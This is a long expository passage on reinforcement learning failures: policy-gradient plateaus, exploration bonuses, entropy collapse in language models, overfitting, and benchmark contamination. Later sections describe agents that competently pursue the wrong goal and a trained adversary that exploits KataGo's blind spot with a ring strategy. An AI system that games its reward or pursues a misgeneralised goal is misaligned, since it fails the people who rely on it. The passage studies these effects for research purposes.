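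The average reward at the unlucky start is about 0.15, so both good actions have large advantages. But the second-best action is five times as likely as the best, and its gradient is 4.4 times as large. The policy comes to choose it most of the time, which raises the average reward to nearly 0.9. By then the best action has become rarer, and its advantage has shrunk to about 0.1. The agent may have learned to fall forward instead of running for the same reason, since falling forward was good enough and much easier to find.

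### Local optimum or plateau

An agent that settles on poor behaviour may be in a local optimum or on a plateau. A local optimum is a policy that no small change can improve, so gradient-based training stays there. On a plateau, some small change would help, but the slope is so slight that training improves the policy very slowly. A graph of the reward looks flat in both cases, and researchers often call both a local optimum.

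In the softmax examples above, which use exact gradients, the traps are plateaus. Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that softmax policy gradients eventually reach the best policy, under three main assumptions. The policy must have a separate adjustable number for every action in every state, as in a table. The gradients must be exact. And training episodes must have some chance of starting in any state whatsoever, which guarantees that the data covers situations the policy would never reach by itself. (The learning rate must also be small enough.)

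Mei and colleagues added a speed limit. For a single decision, after t updates, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2\,t}$$

where c is the lowest probability that the best action has at any time during training. If c is 1%, the formula guarantees a shortfall below 0.05 only after 200,000 updates. They also showed that real traps can exist if some states never appear as starting points. Their example is rather artificial, since its states aren't connected at all, and they left open whether the same thing happens when they are.

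The HalfCheetah agent satisfies none of the three assumptions. It uses a neural network, estimates its gradients from samples, and doesn't start its episodes in the middle of a good run. So we can't use the theorem to determine whether the cheetah on its back would eventually have stood up.

Even where the theorem does apply, convergence may take too long to be useful. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a chain of states, each with at most three actions, in which the best action in one state depends on what the policy does in others. Every state is equally likely as a starting point, and the policy initially gives every action in a state the same probability. Even so, the time needed to learn the right action in each main state grows at least as the 1.5th power of the time for the state two places before it. Ignoring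 constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. This is a deliberately constructed worst case, so it is little evidence of how slow training is on a typical task.

Agarwal and colleagues studied a simpler chain in which every episode starts at one end and the only reward is at the other. If the policy picks the right action less than a quarter of the time in each state, the exact gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. For 600 states it is below 10⁻⁷¹, too small for an ordinary 32-bit number to represent. The combination lock had the same problem. Algorithms that explore systematically can solve this chain in a reasonable number of steps, so the difficulty comes more from policy gradients than from the task.

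### Faster methods can commit too early

One way to escape a plateau is to use the natural policy gradient, which removes the factor π(a) from the update. In the two-action example, an action that starts at 1% probability then needs about 115 updates to reach 50%, instead of 1,350. Li and colleagues think this helps explain the success of PPO, which grew out of the same idea.

The natural gradient's faster convergence depends on exact gradients. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that when the algorithm learns from sampled actions, the natural gradient can settle permanently on a suboptimal action, while the slower, ordinary gradient reaches the best policy with probability 1.

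The difference lies in how quickly the policy stops trying alternatives. Suppose every action earns a positive reward, and the agent picks the same mediocre action several times in a row. With the natural gradient, each pick adds at least a fixed amount to that action's θ, so the chance of trying anything else shrinks by a constant factor. If that chance starts at 10% and falls by a tenth after each step, there is a 36% probability that the agent never tries another action. With the ordinary gradient, the updates get smaller as the policy becomes more certain. The chance of trying something else then falls only about as fast as 1/t, which is slow enough that the agent is certain to do so eventually.

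The baseline, the number that an algorithm subtracts from the return to reduce noise, also affects how quickly the agent commits to an action. In the three-action experiments in *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), a low baseline made the agent commit early, because most rewards exceeded it and so raised the probability of whatever the agent had just done. A high baseline made the agent less inclined to repeat its last action. The baseline that minimises noise can still lead the natural gradient to a poor policy, but some higher baselines prevent this. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that using the value function as the baseline is enough to guarantee that the natural gradient reaches the best policy, and suggests that the main benefit is to reduce commitment rather than noise.

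### When learning one skill blocks another

A neural network uses the same weights for many situations, unlike a table, which keeps every state separate. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) found in *Ray Interference* that this sharing can itself cause learning to plateau.

Their simplest case has two situations and two actions, with a different action correct in each. The situations share one weight that favours one action over the other everywhere, so improving in one tends to harm the other. If J₁ and J₂ are the chances of acting correctly in each situation, then J₁ changes at the rate

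$$\dot J_1 = 2\big[J_1(1-J_1)\big]^2 - J_1(1-J_1)\,J_2(1-J_2)$$

and J₂ follows the same formula with the two swapped. If the agent is right 50% of the time in the first situation and 10% in the second, J₁ rises at a rate of 0.10 while J₂ falls at 0.006. The stronger skill improves and the weaker one gets worse. Later, when J₁ has reached 99% and J₂ has dropped to, say, 5%, the second skill finally starts to improve, but 25 times more slowly than the first one did.

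Supervised learning on the same problem has no such plateau, although the interference is just as strong, because a skill the network lacks produces a large error and so a large correction. A reinforcement learning agent has almost no successes to learn from when it lacks a skill. The plateau requires both interference and data that depends on the agent's current skill. It also disappeared when the researchers gave each situation its own network or collected the data with random actions. When both conditions were present and the initial policy was poor, progress nearly stopped for a stretch in about 20% of runs. With eight situations instead of two, many of the learning curves looked like staircases, and each step took much longer than the one before.

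Schaul and colleagues suspect that interference between skills causes some plateaus in Atari games. In Ms. Pac-Man, avoiding ghosts and eating them are separate skills that could interfere with each other. They didn't test this, and they point out that many deep reinforcement learning agents show no plateaus. Researchers can overlook plateaus when they average over runs, because runs that stall at different times produce a smooth average.

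### Paying the agent to explore

The standard remedies add something to the reward so that the agent keeps trying other actions. The simplest is an entropy bonus, which changes the objective to

$$J + \tau H, \qquad H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)$$

where τ sets the strength of the bonus. In the two-action example, with the better action at 1%, a bonus with τ = 0.1 makes the gradient 5.6 times larger. But the best policy under the new objective picks the better action only 73% of the time. With τ = 0.01, the final policy is almost perfect, but the gradient at 1% is only 1.5 times larger, so the bonus hardly helps the agent escape.

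A designer can use a strong entropy bonus first and remove it later. Mei and colleagues proved that this works for a single decision, but how long the strong bonus must last depends on how much better the best action is than the second best, which nobody knows in advance. They also note that entropy bonuses have a more basic limitation, because they reward randomness whether the agent has tried an action twice or a million times. For the cheetah, this means more twitching at every joint, which is unlikely to produce the coordinated movement needed to stand up.

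A common count bonus adds β/√N to the reward, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state, so the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first. This works well in small grid worlds, but in a game with a moving background, almost every screen is new, so the counts stay near 1. Pseudo-counts avoid this problem by using a model trained to estimate how familiar a screen is.

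Curiosity bonuses reward the agent when its predictions about the environment are wrong. They have had a known flaw since Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed them in 1991. If the environment contains a television showing random static, the agent can never learn to predict the next image, so it keeps receiving the bonus and may watch forever.

Burda and colleagues built this thought experiment in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018). They put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually found the goal consistently. One of the two methods they tested was supposed to ignore anything the agent couldn't control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this protection fails when the agent can change the channel.

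A later method, random network distillation, solves only part of the problem. It runs each screen through a fixed network with random weights and trains a second network to predict the output. Since the output depends only on the current screen, the agent doesn't have to predict anything random. But a television with an endless supply of new images still produces unfamiliar screens. In the maze used in *Beyond Surprise* (2023), where the agent could watch television anywhere, this method gave its highest bonuses for watching. PPO with no bonus scored 0.85, and only the paper's own variant, which rewards new kinds of surprise, did better, with 0.90.

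Schmidhuber's own early solution was to reward the agent for improving its predictions. Static never becomes more predictable, so watching it earns no reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) revives this idea and still describes exploration around such distractions as an open problem.

### Do the bonuses help in ordinary games?

Many exploration bonuses became known for their results on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must perform precise sequences of hundreds of actions between rewards. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the gains came from the bonuses by adding several of them to the same Rainbow agent and leaving everything else unchanged. Recent bonuses didn't significantly improve results on Montezuma's Revenge or on a set of seven games that are hard to explore. On easier games, they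 could do worse than taking an occasional random action.

The team's longer 2020 study covered the whole Atari collection. This time the bonuses raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge, but they gave no meaningful advantage across the hard games as a group, even with a billion frames of training. The researchers suggested that changes to the networks might explain much of the apparent progress on Montezuma's Revenge. These results support Irpan's doubt, two years earlier, that any exploration trick would work everywhere.

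Novelty bonuses can still be part of a successful system. Agent57 uses them and beat the human baseline on every game, but it learns how much to explore in each game instead of using a fixed amount.

*Go-Explore* (2019) instead keeps an archive of the different-looking situations it has reached, with a saved state of the game emulator for each. It repeatedly picks a situation, restores its saved state, plays at random from there, and adds any new situations to the archive. Afterwards, it trains a policy to imitate the best sequences of actions it found.

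Restoring a saved game greatly shortens the search. In a maze with 20 two-way junctions, where every wrong turn is a dead end, an agent that always starts from the entrance reaches the exit about once in a million random attempts. If it can resume from the furthest junction it has reached, it needs about two attempts per junction, or 40 in all.

On Montezuma's Revenge, earlier methods that started without demonstrations had averaged at most about 11,500 points. Go-Explore averaged 43,763, or 666,474 when its archive also used facts about the game that a programmer could easily supply. Its best run scored over 18 million. The later paper *First return, then explore* (2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) reports beating the human world record of 1.2 million. The researchers first had to fix a bug that no earlier agent had scored enough to trigger, in which the software treated passing one million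 points as a loss of a million.

A physical robot can't restore a saved game, so the 2021 work includes a version that trains a policy to travel back to promising situations. Returning then becomes a skill the agent has to learn. This version also learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance quickly. It often reached the treasure room with no lives left, where another bug prevented it from going on to the next level, so the researchers ended each episode at the first death.

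### Entropy collapse in language models

Pretraining gives language models sensible behaviour to begin with, so they rarely get stuck on anything as odd as running upside down. They get stuck through entropy collapse instead. During reinforcement learning, the model's choice of next token quickly becomes almost certain, so its attempts at a problem become nearly identical and give it nothing new to learn from.

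Cui and colleagues measured this in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), using 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Most of the loss of entropy, and most of the improvement in score, came early in training. When they did nothing to preserve entropy, a simple formula connected the score R to the entropy H:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. In a made-up example where a is 0.2 and b is 0.6, the score rises from 27% to 38% as entropy falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Reducing entropy to zero adds only another 2 points, because the score can't exceed b − a, or 40%. On this account, the model improves its score by losing entropy, and stops improving when it has none left.

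Cui and colleagues traced the fall in entropy to the covariance between how likely a token already is and how strongly training reinforces it. Entropy drops when training reinforces likely tokens and rises when it reinforces unlikely ones. A pretrained model's likely tokens are often good, so entropy mostly drops. A small share of tokens with extreme covariance caused most of the drop. Cui and colleagues proposed two remedies: Clip-Cov, which leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov, which penalises large changes to them. KL-Cov beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 2.0 points with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The ceiling in the formula therefore describes one way of training and doesn't limit what a model can learn.

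PPO-style limits on each update also contribute, because they typically stop a token's probability from rising by more than 20% in one round. A token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit so that the probability of unlikely tokens can grow faster.

A higher limit alone wasn't enough for the search agent that Verma trained. Its entropy collapsed at step 30, then exploded in the next two versions. That is also harmful, because a model that picks tokens too randomly writes nonsense. The fifth version, which used Clip-Cov, kept the swings under control.

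### Why diversity keeps falling

A model's outputs can become less varied during training even when its reward can't increase any further. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, analysed this by treating planning as finding a path through a network of points. A one-layer transformer receives a start and a destination, writes out a route, and gets a reward of 1 if every step is valid.

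With this reward, each policy gradient update is equivalent to supervised training on the model's own correct answers. If two routes are equally good, the update raises the probability of whichever one the model sampled. These changes cancel out on average, but in a single run chance can make one route more likely. The model then samples that route more often, and no difference in reward corrects the imbalance. Wang and colleagues proved that the expected distance from an even choice between correct steps never decreases, even after the model gets every training problem right.

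Their experiments matched this. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but by the end it produced only one route for each pair of points. As variety disappeared, accuracy on new pairs fell. GRPO should be less prone to the final stage because it makes no update when every answer in a group is correct. But the drift can still happen while some answers are wrong.

The usual remedy is a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the probability q of each next step that the trained model still uses ends up as

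$$q \propto q_{\text{base}}\; e^{\,v/\lambda}$$

where q_base is the probability before reinforcement learning, v is the chance that the step leads to a valid route, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Take a choice between one step that always works and one that never does, with λ at 0.2. The penalty lets training multiply the odds of the correct step by about 148. If the original model chose it half the time, the trained model chooses it 99% of the time. If the original model chose it only 1% of the time, the trained model gets no further than 60%. A penalty that preserves variety in a good model therefore holds back a weak one.

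Q-learning avoided this trade-off because it gives every valid step the same high value. But it worked only when the program checked each step, and accuracy fell to nearly zero when only complete routes were rewarded. It isn't clear that Q-learning would do as well on a large model, because the experiments used tiny ones, and checking each step is easy for a route but much harder for most reasoning in ordinary language.

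### New abilities or sharper old ones?

Loss of variety raises the question of whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything, or only makes it pick its best existing answers more reliably. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave models k attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving the problem is

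$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Before training, a model might solve one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, the model's average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost always solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

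Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several models and types of task. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts at each problem, but the original models caught up or overtook them with many. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The trained models' correct answers were ones the original models were already fairly likely to give. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's solutions did let a model solve new problems.

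Some correct answers may be lucky guesses. Every answer on the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read solutions to some of the hardest problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. In another 2025 study, Wen and colleagues used a language model to check the reasoning as well as the answer. By that standard, the trained model in their comparison stayed ahead on AIME even with many attempts.

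ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, argued that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles. To prevent entropy collapse, they used a KL penalty and regularly reset the penalty's reference point to the current model. On some logic puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded nearly every time. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. But on several mathematics benchmarks, the score over many attempts stayed level or fell, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) later examined several trained models, including ProRL's, and found that training generally put more correct answers out of reach than it brought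 within reach.

The evidence from 2026 is also divided. The 13-number experiment by Morris and colleagues points towards sharpening. Verma firmly agrees, in a chapter called "RL Sharpens. It Does Not Expand". When Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real software, training eventually became stable, but the model still didn't learn the task, and Verma switched to having it learn from a stronger model. However, these were small models trained on a small budget, and Epoch AI judges that training does bring some new tasks within reach.

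Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, the original model could in principle solve the problem. But few users would say it already had the ability, because it had only a 0.1% chance of succeeding even once in a thousand attempts.

A policy gradient can't reinforce a success that never happens, but practice on easier problems can make a first success on harder ones more likely. Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model made-up operations on strings of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of them. The model became better at combining three or more, which it had never practised. In a controlled study from December 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found real gains when the model had 128 attempts at each problem, but only if pretraining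 had left room for improvement and the training problems were just beyond what the model could already do. Training on problems that were too easy only sharpened existing skills, and the model had nothing to learn from those that were too hard.

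## Overfitting to the training environment

An agent can earn a high score without learning the skill that the score is meant to measure. In supervised learning, researchers check for this by testing a model on examples it was not trained on. In deep reinforcement learning, they long trained and scored each agent in the same game, so they could not tell whether it had learned a general skill or a habit that worked only in that game. Irpan likens this to training on the test set, which is considered unacceptable in other areas of machine learning.

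### Memorised moves

Most Atari games have no randomness, so the same sequence of joystick moves always produces the same result. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits this. It records every sequence it has tried, replays the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random move in search of a better one. It needs only one attempt to learn exactly what a sequence scores, and it never has to react to the screen.

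After 50 million frames, the Brute averaged 6,909 points on Asterix, compared with 3,501 for DQN. On Space Invaders, it averaged 1,432, compared with 673 for DQN. DQN did better on the other three games in the comparison. In an earlier test under different rules, however, the Brute had beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 games.

Machado and colleagues proposed a remedy called sticky actions. At each frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. An agent that responds to the screen loses little, because its new action starts only a third of a frame late on average. With sticky actions, the Brute's score fell to 308 on Asterix and 148 on Space Invaders, while DQN still scored 3,123 and 687. *Dopamine* (2018), a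 software framework for reinforcement learning research, uses sticky actions by default. In Dopamine, they typically lower the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, but Rainbow stays ahead.

Sticky actions don't expose every way a neural network can memorise. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained A3C agents on sets of 10 to 10,000 small mazes and tested them on new ones. The agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, and the best possible score was 2.1. In another version, the team randomly chose whether each object in each training maze was worth collecting. An object's appearance then didn't indicate its value, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes.

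| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents could memorise a thousand mazes almost perfectly. With normal rewards, their training scores were the same whether or not they had learned skills that worked in other mazes. Agents that had overfitted to ten mazes kept their high scores when Zhang and colleagues added sticky actions and random starting positions to those mazes. Unlike the Brute, a network that recognises a maze can get back on course after a wrong step. The researchers therefore recommend testing agents on levels not used in training, even when the environment is noisy.

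### How many levels an agent needs

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how the generalisation gap shrinks as training levels become more varied. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs from left to right past obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so the supply is practically endless. They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on different numbers of levels, using either DQN's small network or a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents completed.

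| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 500 levels, an agent gets about half a million steps on each one, enough for at least 500 attempts. The deeper network completed 99% of those levels but still failed one in five new levels. Other games needed more training levels. In a maze game where the agent saw only its immediate surroundings, the gap between performance on training mazes and new ones was still more than five percentage points with 32,000 training mazes, and it disappeared only at 128,000.

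Training on more levels can also improve performance during training. In a harder version of CoinRun with many coins, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels scored about 16 in both training and testing. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set of levels works as a curriculum, in which skills learned on easy levels help with harder ones.

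*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern across the 16 games of Procgen, which the researchers built to measure generalisation. Agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. In one experiment, the researchers imitated Atari by giving the agent the same levels in the same order every time. In most games it became competent at the first several levels, which looked like progress. Shuffling the levels showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

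Training on a very small set of environments can make an agent perform worse in new ones than it would with no training. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on one level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level, but often scored below random play on others. Better algorithms haven't eliminated the problem. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes significant gaps between training and test performance for PPO in every Procgen game under the standard protocol, which allows 200 or 500 training levels.

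### Right action, wrong cue

An agent can also base its actions on parts of the image that have nothing to do with the task. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example from Sonic the Hedgehog, where an agent's network responded to the timer and the background scenery because both change as the character moves through a level.

Suppose an agent always reaches a certain gap when the clock shows 12 seconds. Jumping at 12 seconds then earns the same reward as jumping at the edge, so training does not favor jumping at the edge. The two rules lead to different behavior only on another level, or when something delays the agent.

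Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for such shortcuts by making Atari games easier, so that extra difficulty couldn't explain an agent's failure. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. The researchers froze the paddle whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This makes no difference to someone following the ball, but the agents' performance dropped. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent had misleadingly highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

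The team tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, and every type of agent did significantly worse overall than on the originals. For 15 of the games, the team recruited about 130 people, who practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played each version for 15 minutes. People did better on the variation in 13 games and worse in two. The variation of Bank Heist, one of those two, wasn't clearly easier, because it added police cars that constantly chased the player. The best deep agent, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games.

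This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between people and agents. The researchers chose the 15 games partly because most agents did badly on variations of them. People could also keep learning while they played, whereas the agents' networks stayed fixed. Even so, one variation of Freeway stops all the traffic on the road that the player has to cross, and an agent that had learned to avoid cars should be able to cross easily.

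The type of network mattered more than the learning algorithm. IMPALA, which uses a deeper network than the other deep agents, still averaged above the human baseline on the variations. Agents that first convert the picture into a list of objects were largely unaffected by changes of colour. One of these, SCoBots, uses decision trees and lost less than 30% of its performance in 9 of the 15 games. But most changes to the gameplay still greatly reduced these agents' performance.

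### Why new levels are like hidden information

In supervised learning, a model that fits enough examples well usually does well on new examples of the same kind. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that fitting the training levels well can fail in reinforcement learning, because the best policy on those levels can be the wrong kind of policy for new ones.

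In one thought experiment, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. After enough practice in a few zoos, it can read their maps perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it can read only 80% of unfamiliar maps, it would do better in a new zoo by looking through the windows.

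The map shows exactly where the otters are, so in the technical sense the robot observes everything it needs. What it lacks is certainty about how to read the map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as hidden information. Given the training levels D, many environments M remain possible, and the expected return on a new level is the average over them:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

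Here J_M is the policy's return if M is the true environment, and P is the probability of each M after training. A policy that maximises this average must account for uncertainty about which M is the true environment. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic POMDP, after the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a task in which the agent can't observe the full state.

In an experiment with pictures of clothing, an agent guesses which of ten categories a picture belongs to, loses a point for each wrong guess, and keeps guessing until it is right. On the training pictures, the best policy is to name the correct category immediately, so DQN learns to give one fixed answer for each picture. If that answer is wrong on a new picture, the agent keeps repeating it.

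Suppose an agent's first guess is right 90% of the time and an episode stops after 100 guesses. An agent that keeps repeating its first guess loses 10 points per picture on average, while one that rules out each wrong category and picks at random from the rest loses 0.5. Both agents recognise clothing equally well and score perfectly in training.

By this argument, a better image network reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, as long as the network still makes mistakes. A policy also needs a way to respond when its first approach fails. Ghosh and colleagues approximate such a policy by combining several policies, and report significant gains on several Procgen games. With enough training zoos, the robot would read unfamiliar maps correctly more than 95% of the time, and using the map would then be the better choice.

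The argument may also explain a result from CoinRun. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights or masking parts of the image, helped agents on new levels, but making their actions more random during training helped more. Ghosh and colleagues point out that adding noise introduces some hidden information into training, so the agent has to learn behaviour that still works when things don't go as expected. But randomness doesn't reliably prevent overfitting. In Zhang and colleagues' mazes, random starts and sticky actions improved results only slightly.

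### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent that falls into a pit on a new level has lost some of its skill, but an agent can also keep its skill and pursue the wrong goal. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the far right in both the training levels and the new ones, so "get the coin" and "run to the right-hand end" earn the same reward. Even the agents with no generalisation gap could therefore have learned either rule.

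Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by moving the coin. Agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level. In another game, agents earned rewards only by using keys to open chests, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, agents kept collecting far more than they could use.

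These agents were rewarded for exactly what the designers wanted, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which exploited a flaw in its reward. But the designers couldn't tell from the training levels which of two rules an agent had learned. An agent that avoids obstacles well but heads for the wrong place could also do more damage than one that gets stuck.

Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. If the coin moves in 2% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 2% of its reward. That is a weak signal, but a million episodes would include about 20,000 in which the coin had moved. The remedy depends on someone realising beforehand that the coin's position matters.

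### Unfamiliar partners and opponents

When other agents are part of the environment, a policy can overfit to them too. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents to play laser tag. They repeated the training five times, changing only the random seed, then paired player 1 from one run with player 2 from another. The agents' average reward was lower with these new partners than with their training partners, by 34% on one map and 72% on another.

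The players in each pair had developed habits that worked only with each other. Lanctot and colleagues reduced the loss considerably by training each player against a mixture of policies instead of a single partner learning alongside it.

An agent's performance can drop even when the new opponent is weaker than the one it trained against. In one of Irpan's projects, he and his colleagues trained an agent against a perfect opponent in a mathematical game with a known best strategy. The agent played well against that opponent but did worse against ones that made mistakes, because it had never faced the positions those mistakes led to. Irpan suspects that self-play, in which an agent plays copies of itself, partly avoids this problem because both sides improve at the same pace and keep challenging each other.

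Self-play can produce very strong Go programs that still have exploitable weaknesses. KataGo, an open-source program that learned mainly through self-play, is much stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat it.

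The attacking program's main strategy is to get KataGo to surround a small group of stones with a large ring, and then to surround the ring. KataGo misjudges the danger until it is too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program. KataGo had trained on a vast number of games against itself, but apparently too few of them included positions like these.

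Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first, already used by KataGo's developers, was to add examples of the trick to its training. The second was to alternate for several rounds between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. The third was to build a Go program with a different kind of network, a vision transformer. Some defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring.

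These attackers could play as many games as needed against an opponent that never changed, which few human players could do. KataGo remains superhuman against ordinary opponents, but a high average score gives little protection against an opponent that searches for weaknesses. Once a program has found a weakness, people can learn to use it.

### When the test is already in the training data

A language model can overfit before reinforcement learning begins, because its pretraining text may contain the problems that researchers later use to test it. Shao and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialized for mathematics, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy by 29.1 percentage points, rewarding certain wrong answers by 24.1, and rewarding answers at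 random by 21.4.

The same rewards did little for models from the Llama and OLMo families, and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues' explanation is that the training strengthened habits the Qwen model already had. One was writing Python code while reasoning, without running it. The model's answers were more often right when they contained code, and the share of answers with code rose from about 65% to over 90% during training.

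A random reward should push the probability of a token up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the same 20% limits on each update that contribute to entropy collapse. The limits never stop a token with a 90% probability from becoming more likely, but if its probability falls below 72%, training can raise it but not lower it further. As a result, likely tokens become more likely on balance. When the researchers removed the limits, random rewards no longer gave consistent gains.

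*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reason why strengthening Qwen's habits would help. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had very probably seen many MATH-500 problems in pretraining, so an update that favoured its most likely output could bring out a memorised answer. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a set of problems published after the Qwen model's release, Qwen completed none.

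Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards reliably improved performance on these problems, but random and incorrect rewards didn't. This is strong evidence that random rewards don't teach mathematics, but it doesn't show how much of the original gain came from memorised answers. The habit of writing code could also account for some of it.

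A rise in Qwen's score on a public test is poor evidence that a new training method works. This also applies to the 13-number experiment by Morris and colleagues, which used a Qwen model. The evidence is stronger if the method also improves unrelated models on problems written after those models were released, and if it clearly outperforms training with random rewards.

### What more variety can fix

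There is good evidence that training on varied levels reduces overfitting. It closed the gap between training and test performance in CoinRun, and it sometimes improved training performance as well. But it prepares an agent only for the kinds of variation the level generator produces. CoinRun's generator changed the obstacles and scenery but never moved the coin, so training on more of its levels couldn't correct the agents that ran past the coin. Cobbe and colleagues note an earlier finding that agents' success on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had produced their training levels.

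Robotics researchers apply the same idea to simulators, where it is called domain randomisation. They vary properties such as friction, lighting and surface texture so that the real world may look like another variation. This has helped some policies trained in simulation work on physical robots. But too much variation can hurt performance, because a robot that can't tell whether the floor is slippery has to walk carefully everywhere, even on carpet. It can do better if its policy has a memory and can infer from the robot's first few steps how slippery the floor is. Ghosh and colleagues call for this kind of adaptation.

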